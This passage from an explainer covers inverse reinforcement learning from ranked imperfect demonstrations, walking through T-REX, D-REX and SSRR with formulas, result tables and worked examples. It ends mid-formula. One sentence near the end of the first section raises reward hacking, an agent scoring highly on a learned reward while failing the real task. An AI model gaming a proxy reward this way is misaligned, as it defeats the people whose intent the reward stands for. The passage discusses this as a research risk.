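# Learning a reward from ranked imperfect demonstrations in order to outperform the demonstrator

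## Why does imitation usually stop at the demonstrator's level?

Learning from ranked demonstrations trains an artificial agent using imperfect attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best. An algorithm infers a reward function, a rule for scoring behavior, that explains the order. The agent then trains to earn as much of that reward as it can. The aim is to work out what the demonstrators were trying to do and to do it better than they did.

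*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested its algorithm, T-REX, on Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. T-REX was given 12 recordings of novice human players, with the score masked on the screen. The recordings were ranked by the game's own score, so no person had to judge the play. The novices averaged 290 points, and the best scored 470. The trained agent averaged 1,092 points in the best of three runs. The method failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game where the novices averaged 1,275 points and the agent scored zero.

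A conventional imitation method would have used the same recordings to learn to play like a novice. Most such methods are limited in this way by the objective they optimize.

### States, actions, policies and returns

Researchers usually model this kind of task as a Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, which in an Atari game is roughly what the screen shows. The agent chooses an action, such as moving left or firing, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the action. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states (and actions, if recorded) in one attempt.

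The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return of a policy is

*J*(π | *R*) = E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ) ],

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a policy with a high expected return, mostly by trial and error, shifting its policy toward behavior that earned more reward. This requires a reward function, which is hard to write down for many tasks. Driving is the standard example, because a good driver trades off speed, safety and comfort in proportions that are hard to specify. When no reward function is available, the agent can learn from demonstrations instead. It assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing some true reward, which the agent cannot see,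 and tries to learn the task from the demonstrator's behavior alone.

### Copying the actions

Behavioral cloning is the most direct method of imitation. It treats the demonstrator's action in each recorded state as correct and trains a policy to make those actions as probable as possible. This objective does not include the true reward, so if a novice walks into enemy fire one time in five, a perfect clone does too.

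Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect a cloned policy to perform about as well as the demonstrator's average. They allow for a slight gain if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniformly random, because the sensible action is then still the most common one in each state, and a policy that favors common actions avoids some of the mistakes. But if the demonstrator makes the same mistake consistently, such as always firing too late, the policy copies it.

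The theory of cloning also measures the clone against the expert. *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification* (Schapire, 2010) bounds the difference in value between the two by a term of order √ε, where ε is the rate at which the clone picks the wrong action. As ε falls to zero, the clone's performance converges on the expert's, so the theorem guarantees at best that the clone will match the expert.

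Cloning also adds errors. The clone trains only on states the demonstrator visited, so one wrong action can take it to a state where it has not learned what to do, and further errors follow. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step, never recovers from its first error, and loses one unit of reward at every step from then on. The chance it has gone wrong by step *t* is about ε*t*, and the expected loss over a task of *T* steps is about ε*T*²/2. For an error rate of one in ten thousand and a task of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 units, compared with about 0.1 for a clone that recovers immediately from each error.

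*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) similarly attributes this quadratic growth to the inability to recover from a mistake. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that no better general guarantee of this type exists for cloning.

One remedy for compounding errors is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the teacher labels each state the learner reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) credits the method with reducing the growth of the error from quadratic to linear in the length of the task. However, DAgger needs a teacher available during training, and the new labels are still the teacher's own choices, so the method helps the learner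 match the teacher but not surpass them. It is also uncertain how much of cloning's poor record comes from compounding errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments favoring DAgger typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes.

### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior, then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that IRL avoids the compounding error of behavioral cloning because it learns a reward that scores some whole trajectories above others, instead of fitting decisions one step at a time. An agent with a reward can also work out what to do in states the demonstrator never reached.

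An agent that knows the goal need not repeat the demonstrator's blunders, but IRL does not reliably remove this first defect because it infers the goal from behavior it assumes is optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If the behavior was poor, a method that makes this assumption will look for a reward under which poor play is the best play.

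Feature matching shows the consequence most plainly. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit something. Write φ(*s*) for the list of features in state *s*, *w* for the unknown weights, and μ(π) for the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The expected return of π is then *w* · μ(π). Their algorithm finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, and because the weights are bounded in size, it follows that

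|*J*(π) − *J*(expert)| = |*w* · (μ(π) − μ(expert))| ≤ ε.

The method is attractive because the learner never has to discover the weights. But the bound holds in both directions. Syed and Schapire note in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the apprentice is certain to do almost as well as the expert, and at most slightly better.

Maximum entropy IRL reaches a similar result without the hand-made features. It searches for a reward that rates the demonstrator highly and other policies poorly. Many policies may fit the same demonstrations, and the method selects the most random one (the one with the highest entropy) to avoid assuming more than the data support. Ho and Ermon described each policy by its occupancy measure ρ(*s*, *a*), which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits state *s* and takes action *a* there. They showed that if the reward function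 can take any form and nothing penalizes its complexity, an agent that optimizes the learned reward has exactly the same occupancy measure as the expert.

In their proof, the learned reward assigns a value to each state-action pair so that an agent maximizing reward and entropy together visits every pair exactly as often as the expert did. The expected return under any reward *r* is the sum of ρ(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*) over all pairs, where the occupancy measure ρ describes how often a policy visits each pair. Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore earn equal returns under every possible reward, including the true one, so an agent that succeeds perfectly at this kind of IRL performs only as well as the demonstrator.

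Exact matching is impractical with a finite set of recordings because it would forbid every state-action pair missing from them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the algorithm that Ho and Ermon built on this analysis, matches approximately. It trains an agent against a discriminator. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's, while the agent earns reward for behavior that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. The agent therefore does best when its behavior is indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, including the demonstrator's poor habits.

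### A reward of zero fits any behavior

There is a deeper reason why IRL relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is good. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy earns a return of zero, so every policy is optimal. The all-zero reward is therefore always a possible solution to the IRL problem, whatever the demonstrator did, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. It is also useless, because an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

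Reward ambiguity means that different reward functions can fit the same evidence, and the all-zero reward is the extreme case. More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior leaves the reward undetermined.

An IRL method therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards, and the usual rules favor rewards under which the demonstrated policy scores clearly higher than the alternatives. This is sensible when the demonstrator is an expert. But suppose a novice at Space Invaders spends most of the game hiding behind a barrier. The recordings are equally consistent with a player who wants to destroy aliens but is bad at it and with a player who likes hiding. The usual rules will select a reward for hiding, because the demonstrator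 does well under it.

Ranking the demonstrations rules out the all-zero reward. The reward function has to give a higher-ranked demonstration a higher total than a lower-ranked one, and the all-zero reward gives both the same total. Brown and colleagues point out that a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations is enough.

### What counts as better than the demonstrator

"Better-than-demonstrator" can mean better than the average demonstration or better than the best one, and the difference can be large. Brown and colleagues define both in their paper on D-REX, a successor to T-REX that produces its own ranking. Let *D* be the set of demonstrations and *R*\* the true reward. A policy π beats the average demonstration if its expected return *J*(π | *R*\*) exceeds the mean return of the trajectories in *D*, and it beats the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest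 of those returns. In the Space Invaders case, an agent averaging 400 points would pass the first test and fail the second. Both tests are relative to the demonstrations, so weak demonstrations make them easy to pass.

The D-REX experiments include results for behavioral cloning and GAIL on nine tasks, two simulated robot tasks (Hopper and HalfCheetah) and seven Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. All figures are returns under the true reward, and those for the two imitation methods are the best averages from three training runs.

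| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 |
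| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

Imitation beat the average demonstration in 6 of the 18 results and the best demonstration in 2. Cloning's win on Q\*bert is weak evidence because its scores had a standard deviation of 721. GAIL's win on Hopper looks real, because in the T-REX experiments the Hopper robot trained with GAIL also traveled farther than the best demonstration at all three levels of demonstration quality. A policy trained on limited data only approximates the demonstrator, so it can perform better or worse. Imitation is not designed to produce better performance, though, and on most tasks it did not.

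### An earlier exception

Syed and Schapire had already shown how an apprentice could beat its demonstrator by design. They kept Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of features but assumed that the designer knows whether each feature contributes positively or negatively, though not how much it matters. The designer can then define every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal, which means that no weight is negative.

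They then treated learning as a game between two players. The apprentice picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert. The value of the game is

*v*\* = max over policies π of min over weights *w* of [ *w* · μ(π) − *w* · μ(expert) ].

The value of this game, *v*\*, is never negative. By a standard theorem, the value is the same if the opponent commits to its weights first. The apprentice can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy achieves more than the expert on every feature, *v*\* is positive, and that policy is better whatever the true weights are. The algorithm approximates the solution in rounds. In each round, it moves weight toward the features on which the apprentice compares worst with the expert, then finds a good policy for the new weights. With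 high probability, the final policy's return is at least the expert's plus *v*\*, minus a small error.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced both the speed and the collision rate, while the new algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second. Feature matching copied this behavior too, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

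When the algorithm ran with no demonstrator at all, it again drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Apparently the bad driver had taught it nothing, and the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of which features were good. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but doing so for every feature forces *v*\* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert. The approach also depends on someone writing down suitable features, which is feasible for a toy highway but much harder for raw video.

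A ranking can replace the designer's list of signs. It provides information that plain imitation lacks, namely which attempts came closer to the goal, and the algorithm infers what distinguishes them. But the agent must then maximize a reward inferred from a few examples, and it may score highly on that reward while doing badly at the real task (reward hacking). An imitator at least has human behavior as its target. Does an agent trained on a ranking stay similarly tied to human behavior, or does it carry the same risks as any other agent that optimizes a learned proxy for what people want?

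## How does T-REX turn a ranking into a reward?

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) first fits the reward, then trains the policy in a separate stage. The policy never trains on the demonstrations themselves, so the agent learns from them only through the reward.

### Scoring states and adding up the scores

T-REX takes as input a list of *m* trajectories, τ₁ to τₘ, ordered from worst to best. It needs the states but not the actions, so for an Atari game a video of the screen is enough. Brown and colleagues don't specify how to rank the demonstrations. A person might compare them two at a time or rate each one on a scale, but T-REX uses only the resulting order.

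A neural network takes in a single state *s* and outputs a number, r̂(*s*), which is the learned reward for that state. Adding these numbers over a trajectory gives its predicted return:

Ĵ(τ) = Σ r̂(*s*), summed over the states *s* in τ.

The network starts with random parameters, so at first the totals are arbitrary. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores for single states add up to totals that put whole attempts in the same order as the ranking. Nobody labels individual states as good or bad.

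### The ranking loss

Training needs a measure of error. A count of the pairs in the wrong order would be one, but a small change in the parameters usually leaves that count unchanged, so it gives no direction for improvement. T-REX instead converts each pair of predicted returns into a probability. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the predicted probability of the correct order is

*P* = exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / [exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ)].

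This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which T-REX builds on, used the same formula. It compares the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Only the difference matters here too, because the formula simplifies to *P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(Ĵ(τⱼ) − Ĵ(τᵢ))]).

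The loss is the sum of −log *P* over all the pairs, using the natural logarithm. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. It turns reward learning into the classification problem of predicting which of two trajectories ranks higher.

If the worse trajectory in a pair has a predicted return of 2 and the better one has 3, the probability of the correct order is e³ / (e² + e³) = 20.09 / 27.47, or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

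Training raises the better trajectory's predicted return and lowers the worse one's, because both changes reduce the loss. When the better trajectory's return rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − *P*, or 0.27, and it grows at the same rate when the worse one's return rises. If one training step moves each return by half of 0.27, the returns become 3.13 and 1.87, the probability rises to 0.78 and the loss drops to 0.25.

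| Predicted return, worse trajectory | Predicted return, better trajectory | Probability of the correct order | Loss | Size of the push on each total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training changes the reward strongly when it puts a pair in the wrong order, and barely changes it once the pair is in the right order by a wide margin. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it.

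Because the predicted return is a sum of predicted rewards, training pushes the reward up equally for every state in the better trajectory and down equally for every state in the worse one. These pushes cancel for features that appear equally often in both. In Space Invaders, the player's ship is on the screen in both good and bad games, but screens with few aliens left appear mostly in good games, so their predicted reward rises.

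The same process lets the reward extend past the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues searched recorded Space Invaders games for the screens their trained network scored highest and lowest. The highest showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared all the aliens. The lowest showed the start of a game. They also covered small patches of the image one at a time to see which ones changed the score. The score depended on the aliens and barriers, but in the top-scoring screen it did not depend on the ship's position.

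The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that whoever supplies the ranking makes mistakes at random, and more often when two attempts are close in quality. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, warns that a real teacher may have systematic biases that the model does not capture, which can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

### Getting enough training data from twelve demonstrations

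In the Atari experiments, T-REX had 12 demonstrations per game, which form 66 distinct pairs (12 × 11 / 2). A person can sort the demonstrations with fewer than 66 judgments, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Sixty-six examples are very few for a network that has to learn from raw images, so T-REX trains on snippets. It picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a short snippet of the same length from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues sampled 6,000 pairs, with snippets of 50 to 100 observations. For the simulated robots, which had to move forward as fast as possible without falling, they sampled 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets from 1,000-step trajectories. Two such trajectories contain over 900,000 snippet pairs, although most overlap heavily.

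The inherited labels are often wrong. A strong game of Space Invaders includes moments when the player is hit, and a weak game includes moments when the player shoots several aliens in a row. If T-REX pairs those two moments, it labels being hit as better. Brown and colleagues accept this noise in return for more data. The noise should do limited harm if good moments are more common in good games, because the errors then partly cancel over thousands of pairs.

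Christiano and colleagues guard against wrong labels by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answered at random. The T-REX loss does not include this assumption, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a large effect. If the predicted returns differ by 5 in the opposite direction from the label, the loss is 5.01, compared with 2.88 under the 10% assumption.

On the racing game Enduro, agents trained on a reward learned from short snippets could not score any points, so Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories. To make the trajectories manageable and different from one another, they dropped up to five frames from the start of each and kept only every third to sixth frame of the rest.

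Overfitting is the other danger with so little data. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random snippet pairs and averaged their outputs to reduce the effect of any one network's quirks. They first divided each network's output by its standard deviation so that a network with large outputs wouldn't dominate the average. Averaging discards any disagreement among the five, whereas a successor method, Bayesian REX, keeps a distribution over candidate rewards.

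### Optimizing the finished reward

Once the network has learned to predict the ranking, T-REX freezes it and trains an agent, using the network's score for each state the agent reaches as the reward. The agent is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. On Atari, training ran for 50 million frames per game.

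Separating the two stages saves a lot of computation. Course slides from UT Austin, where three of the four T-REX authors worked, contrast T-REX with standard IRL, which keeps training policies while it searches for a reward. T-REX fits its reward to a fixed set of recordings, without needing access to the environment, and then solves a single reinforcement learning problem.

The reward can also be used without reinforcement learning. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) adapted the first stage of T-REX to score a robot arm's motions by how easily an observer could tell what the arm was reaching for. It ranked pairs of motions using existing legibility scores and trained a network with T-REX's summed rewards and loss. The paper's own method, which learned from the scores themselves instead of only the order, produced better models from less data.

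A ranking does not record how much better one demonstration is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, note that a pair with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. A network can learn that the second gap is larger only if other pairs happen to cover the rewards in between.

Comparisons between snippets of equal length also do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the score of every state raises both totals by the same amount, so the loss does not change. But the agent's behavior might change a great deal, because it gains by prolonging the game if every state has a positive reward and by ending it quickly if every reward is negative. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their rewards to an average of zero, and also rescaled them to a constant spread.

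For Atari, Brown and colleagues passed each score through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. They did this because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so the agent always gains reward by surviving. This suits most arcade games but would suit a task like parking a car less well.

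The sigmoid can even reverse the order that the network learned. Suppose one trajectory has two states with scores of 10 and −8, for a total of 2, and another has two states with scores of 0.5 each, for a total of 1. After the sigmoid, the first trajectory's total is about 1.00 and the second's is about 1.24. The ranking loss uses the totals before the sigmoid, so the agent's reward can misrank trajectories even if the network reproduces the ranking perfectly.

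### Choices that bring in knowledge of the task

Cutting demonstrations into snippets and averaging several networks require no knowledge of what the task is. Other parts of the experiments do.

When T-REX samples a pair of snippets on most Atari games, the snippet from the better demonstration must start at the same time step as the one from the worse demonstration, or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than sampling the two independently, and they suggest two likely reasons. It avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one, when the good player has not yet had time to achieve anything. It also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

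A third-party implementation of the algorithm, *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, labels this rule a "progress prior". The rule assumes that later states in a game tend to be better, which is information the ranking doesn't contain. This assumption is reasonable for Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks, but would be wrong for balancing a pole, where the last second should look like the first. The rule also makes it harder to tell what the network has learned. In Breakout, the highest-scoring screen had many bricks missing and the lowest had none missing. The network could have produced that result by learning the value of breaking bricks or by learning only to tell late screens from early ones.

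**Masking the score display.** Atari games show the score on the screen, so a network could predict the ranking by reading the score, or even by counting its digits, without learning anything about play. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and the number of lives in every game, and other indicators in particular games: the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the car's race position in Enduro, and the oxygen meter and count of rescued divers in Seaquest. This masking relies on knowledge of the task, because someone has to know what each indicator means. It also prevents the learned reward from depending directly on a quantity such as the remaining oxygen, even where it matters to the player.

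The end of an episode can reveal the goal in a similar way. Some standard robot tasks stop when the robot falls over, which can itself discourage falling. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and hid lost lives and game endings from their Atari agents, so that human feedback would be the only guide to the task.

The simulated robots' true reward includes a penalty for using large forces at the joints. Brown and colleagues added this penalty to the learned reward, describing it as a standard safety prior for robotics, so the agent received part of the true reward directly. When they trained the robots on the penalty alone, the robots did not learn to move forward, so the forward motion depended on the learned reward. The penalty may still have affected how the robots moved. Christiano and colleagues instead removed the penalty, reasoning that a person watching a video cannot see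 joint forces and so cannot express a preference about them.

### Judging once or throughout training

Christiano and colleagues developed their method for tasks that people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate. While the agent acts and learns from the current reward network, people compare pairs of short clips of its recent behavior, and the network trains on their answers. New behavior appears in the clips as the agent improves or goes wrong, so the next judgments can change the reward.

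For Atari, people answered 5,500 such queries. The first 500 clip pairs came from an untrained agent, and queries became less frequent as training went on. The reward network trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that recent behavior had enough influence.

Ibarz and colleagues combined this approach with demonstrations. Their agent first imitates an expert, then trains on a reward learned from comparisons. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start. Most labels came from a program that used the game score, but in some experiments human annotators labeled new clips about every six hours. The agent took about 1.2 million steps between those sessions and 50 million steps overall, so the annotators had roughly 40 chances to correct the reward.

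T-REX collects every judgment before the agent's first action, and nobody evaluates what the agent does with the reward, so the method needs much less supervision. Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with 3,400 labels for Ibarz and colleagues. They may be understating the difference, because the scores they quote come from runs that Ibarz and colleagues say used the full schedule. However, the counts are not equivalent measures of effort, because a T-REX comparison covers two complete demonstrations, while each clip in the other method lasts about 1.7 seconds.

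The labels also mean different things. Christiano and colleagues told their annotators to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. A T-REX snippet inherits its label from how the whole attempt turned out, and the progress rule is designed to favor later stages of the game. This label is less accurate about the few seconds in the snippet, but it can reflect the long-term value of a position. For example, setting up a good shot might seem unimportant in a clip of under two seconds.

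The timing of the judgments matters most when the agent does something new. The ranking covers only the states in the demonstrations, and a successful T-REX agent will reach states outside them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) identifies this distribution shift as a weakness of optimizing a fixed reward. After agents trained only on early judgments behaved strangely, Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". But their early clips came from an untrained agent, whereas a T-REX ranking covers attempts of varying quality, which gives the network some evidence of what improvement looks like. If the reward it learns is still wrong for unfamiliar behavior, T-REX has no later round of judgments in which a person could correct it.

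## Where does the ranking come from when nobody supplies one?

A ranking is the only judgment of quality that T-REX receives, and many sets of demonstrations don't come with one. The demonstrations may be too similar for a person to rank, or nobody may have the time. The *D-REX Project Page* gives the example of a robot learning a task from YouTube videos, with no information about which ones show a good performance.

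The two main substitutes for a human ranking are noise injection and the order in which a learner produced its attempts. Noise injection replaces some of a policy's actions with random ones to produce worse attempts.

### Watching a learner improve

People who practice a task usually get better at it, so the order of their attempts is evidence of quality. Brown and colleagues tested this in the T-REX paper on simulated robot tasks. Their demonstrator was a reinforcement learning agent, and they saved its policy every five training steps and recorded one trajectory from each saved policy. In the main experiments they ranked these trajectories by true return, but for this test they ranked them in the order the policies were saved, assuming that later ones were better. On most of the robot tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true ranking.

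An agent's performance goes up and down during training, so ranking its trajectories by when they were produced introduces mistakes. T-REX can tolerate some of them. On the Hopper task, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighboring trajectories in a correct ranking and found that the method performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Because the swaps were between neighbors, most of the wrong pairs were probably close in quality. Ranking a terrible attempt above a good one could hurt performance more.

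The order of the attempts is informative only if something drives the learner to improve. In this experiment the agent was training on the true reward, so the timestamps carried information about that reward. A person practicing a game gets similar feedback from the score. Timestamps are of little use for ranking recordings of people who have stopped improving, or recordings collected from many different people, but noise injection doesn't need a history of practice.

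### Making worse attempts on purpose

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) relies on the fact that a policy is easier to spoil than to improve. If a policy has some skill, replacing a few of its actions with random ones should make it perform worse, and replacing more should make it worse still. The algorithm can then rank the attempts by how much it disturbed them. It has five steps:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioral cloning. Brown and colleagues used one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game.
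2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise follows the clone. The Atari experiments used five levels from 0.02 to 1, with 20 runs at each. The robot experiments used 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each.
3. Rank the runs. A run with less noise ranks above a run with more noise, and runs at the same level count as equal.
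4. Train the reward. The network learns from snippets of the ranked runs with the same loss as T-REX.
5. Optimize the reward. PPO trains a new policy on the finished reward.

The 100 Atari runs form 4,000 ranked pairs, compared with 66 pairs from the 12 demonstrations in T-REX. Generating more pairs takes only simulator time. For each game, Brown and colleagues cut 40,000 pairs of snippets from these runs.

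With this ranking, the network learns to reward whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases. In Breakout, a noisier player misses the ball more often and clears fewer bricks, so the network predicts a higher reward for screens with many missing bricks.

Earlier methods also compared demonstrations with random or disturbed trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe two of these methods as special cases of D-REX that use a single noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of predefined features. Using several noise levels gives the network examples of partial as well as complete failure.

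Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions, because it uses behavioral cloning. A YouTube video shows only the states, so the tested version couldn't learn from the videos in the project page's example. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing behavioral cloning with a method that imitates from observations alone, but they leave this to future work.

### Does more noise mean worse performance?

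D-REX depends on the assumption that a noisier policy performs worse. Brown and colleagues support it with a simple calculation. Let β be the probability that the clone would choose the optimal action in a given state. A noisy policy takes the optimal action when the noise leaves the clone's choice alone, which has probability 1 − ε, and the clone's choice is right, which has probability β. The share of suboptimal actions is therefore

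1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.6, the clone takes a suboptimal action 40% of the time without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5, and 100% at ε = 1. A 1,000-step run averages 700 suboptimal actions at ε = 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 15, and 850 at ε = 0.75. In runs this long, chance would almost never reverse the order of the two noise levels.

The calculation makes several simplifications:

- each state has only one optimal action
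- the states in a run are independent of one another
- β is the same in every state
- there are so many possible actions that a random choice is almost never the optimal one.

The assumption of many actions hides an important condition. If there are *n* actions, a random choice is optimal 1/*n* of the time, and the paper's exact expression for the share of suboptimal actions rearranges to

(1 − β) + ε(β − 1/*n*).

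With four actions and β = 0.6, the share of actions other than the best one rises from 40% to 75% as the noise goes from zero to its maximum. With β = 0.2, it falls from 80% to 75%, so D-REX would rank the runs in reverse order. In this model, the noise ranking is correct only if β is greater than 1/*n*, that is, if the clone picks the best action more often than chance.

Assuming independent states is also unrealistic, because a clone's errors compound. Brown and colleagues add a bound that allows for this when the clone imitates an expert. Its loss relative to the expert is at most *T*² times the share of suboptimal actions, where *T* is the length of the task. This bound rises with the noise, but the loss itself need not, so the assumption still needs testing in practice.

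Brown and colleagues tested whether clones perform worse with more noise by measuring their true return at increasing noise levels on the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots and seven Atari games. With little noise, the clones tended to score about as well as the average demonstration. As the noise increased, the average return fell almost steadily until it reached the level of random play. These are averages over 5 runs per noise level for the robots and 20 for Atari, so they don't show that every noisier run was worse.

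Brown and colleagues picked partly trained demonstrators that performed significantly better than random play, which helped because it left room for performance to fall. The clone also has to be better than random, which a good enough demonstrator doesn't guarantee. The HalfCheetah clone, for example, had a negative average return although its demonstration's return was positive.

In the experiments, more noise did not reliably mean worse play. On most of the Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that always takes its preferred action may never do so. An occasional random action can restart play. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest Atari noise level slightly above zero. For a related reason, they also placed recordings of a player doing nothing at the bottom of the ranking.

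The order is also unreliable when two noise levels are close together. For the robots, Brown and colleagues discarded any pair of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which removed 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. The formula shows roughly why this helps, though its assumptions don't exactly fit the robots' continuous actions. With β = 0.6, a 50-step snippet, the longest used for the robots, averages 35 suboptimal actions at ε = 0.5 and 36.5 at ε = 0.55, and the noisier snippet has fewer of them about a third of the time. At ε = 0.8 the average is 44, and a snippet has fewer suboptimal actions than one at ε = 0.5 only about 1 time in 100.

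### Estimating how much worse each run is

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not their values. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this loses important information. Suppose D-REX ranks three runs with noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. The ranking loss pushes the predicted return of the middle run below that of the best run and above that of the worst. If the predicted returns of the best and worst runs are fixed at 10 and 0, these two pushes balance when the middle run gets 5, exactly halfway between them.

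The loss doesn't include the amount of noise, so noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% would give the same result. Yet a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as a run with none.

This proof treats the three predicted returns as numbers that training can set freely. A real reward network scores states, and a run with 1% noise will often pass through much the same states as a run with none, so their predicted returns should be close. D-REX also spaces its noise levels fairly evenly, so the extreme example doesn't arise in its experiments. Performance can still drop unevenly, though, because a policy might recover easily from occasional random actions but collapse once they become frequent.

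Chen and colleagues trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five robot tasks, then injected noise to measure its effect on performance. Performance followed a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve whose position and steepness varied with the task. The fitted sigmoids had an average *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 under the D-REX assumption.

The Atari half of this evidence is weak because a sigmoid with four adjustable parameters can closely fit almost any data from five noise levels. The robot tasks had 20 levels, so they are a better test. But all of these curves come from fully trained agents, and a clone of a poor demonstrator may degrade differently.

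Their alternative to D-REX, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates the curve and uses it to set a numerical target for each run. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL in which the discriminator also supplies a reward function. AIRL produces an initial policy and an initial reward from the demonstrations. SSRR runs the policy at different noise levels, adds up the initial reward for each run, and fits the curve

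σ(ε) = *c* / (1 + exp[−*k*(ε − *x*₀)]) + *y*₀

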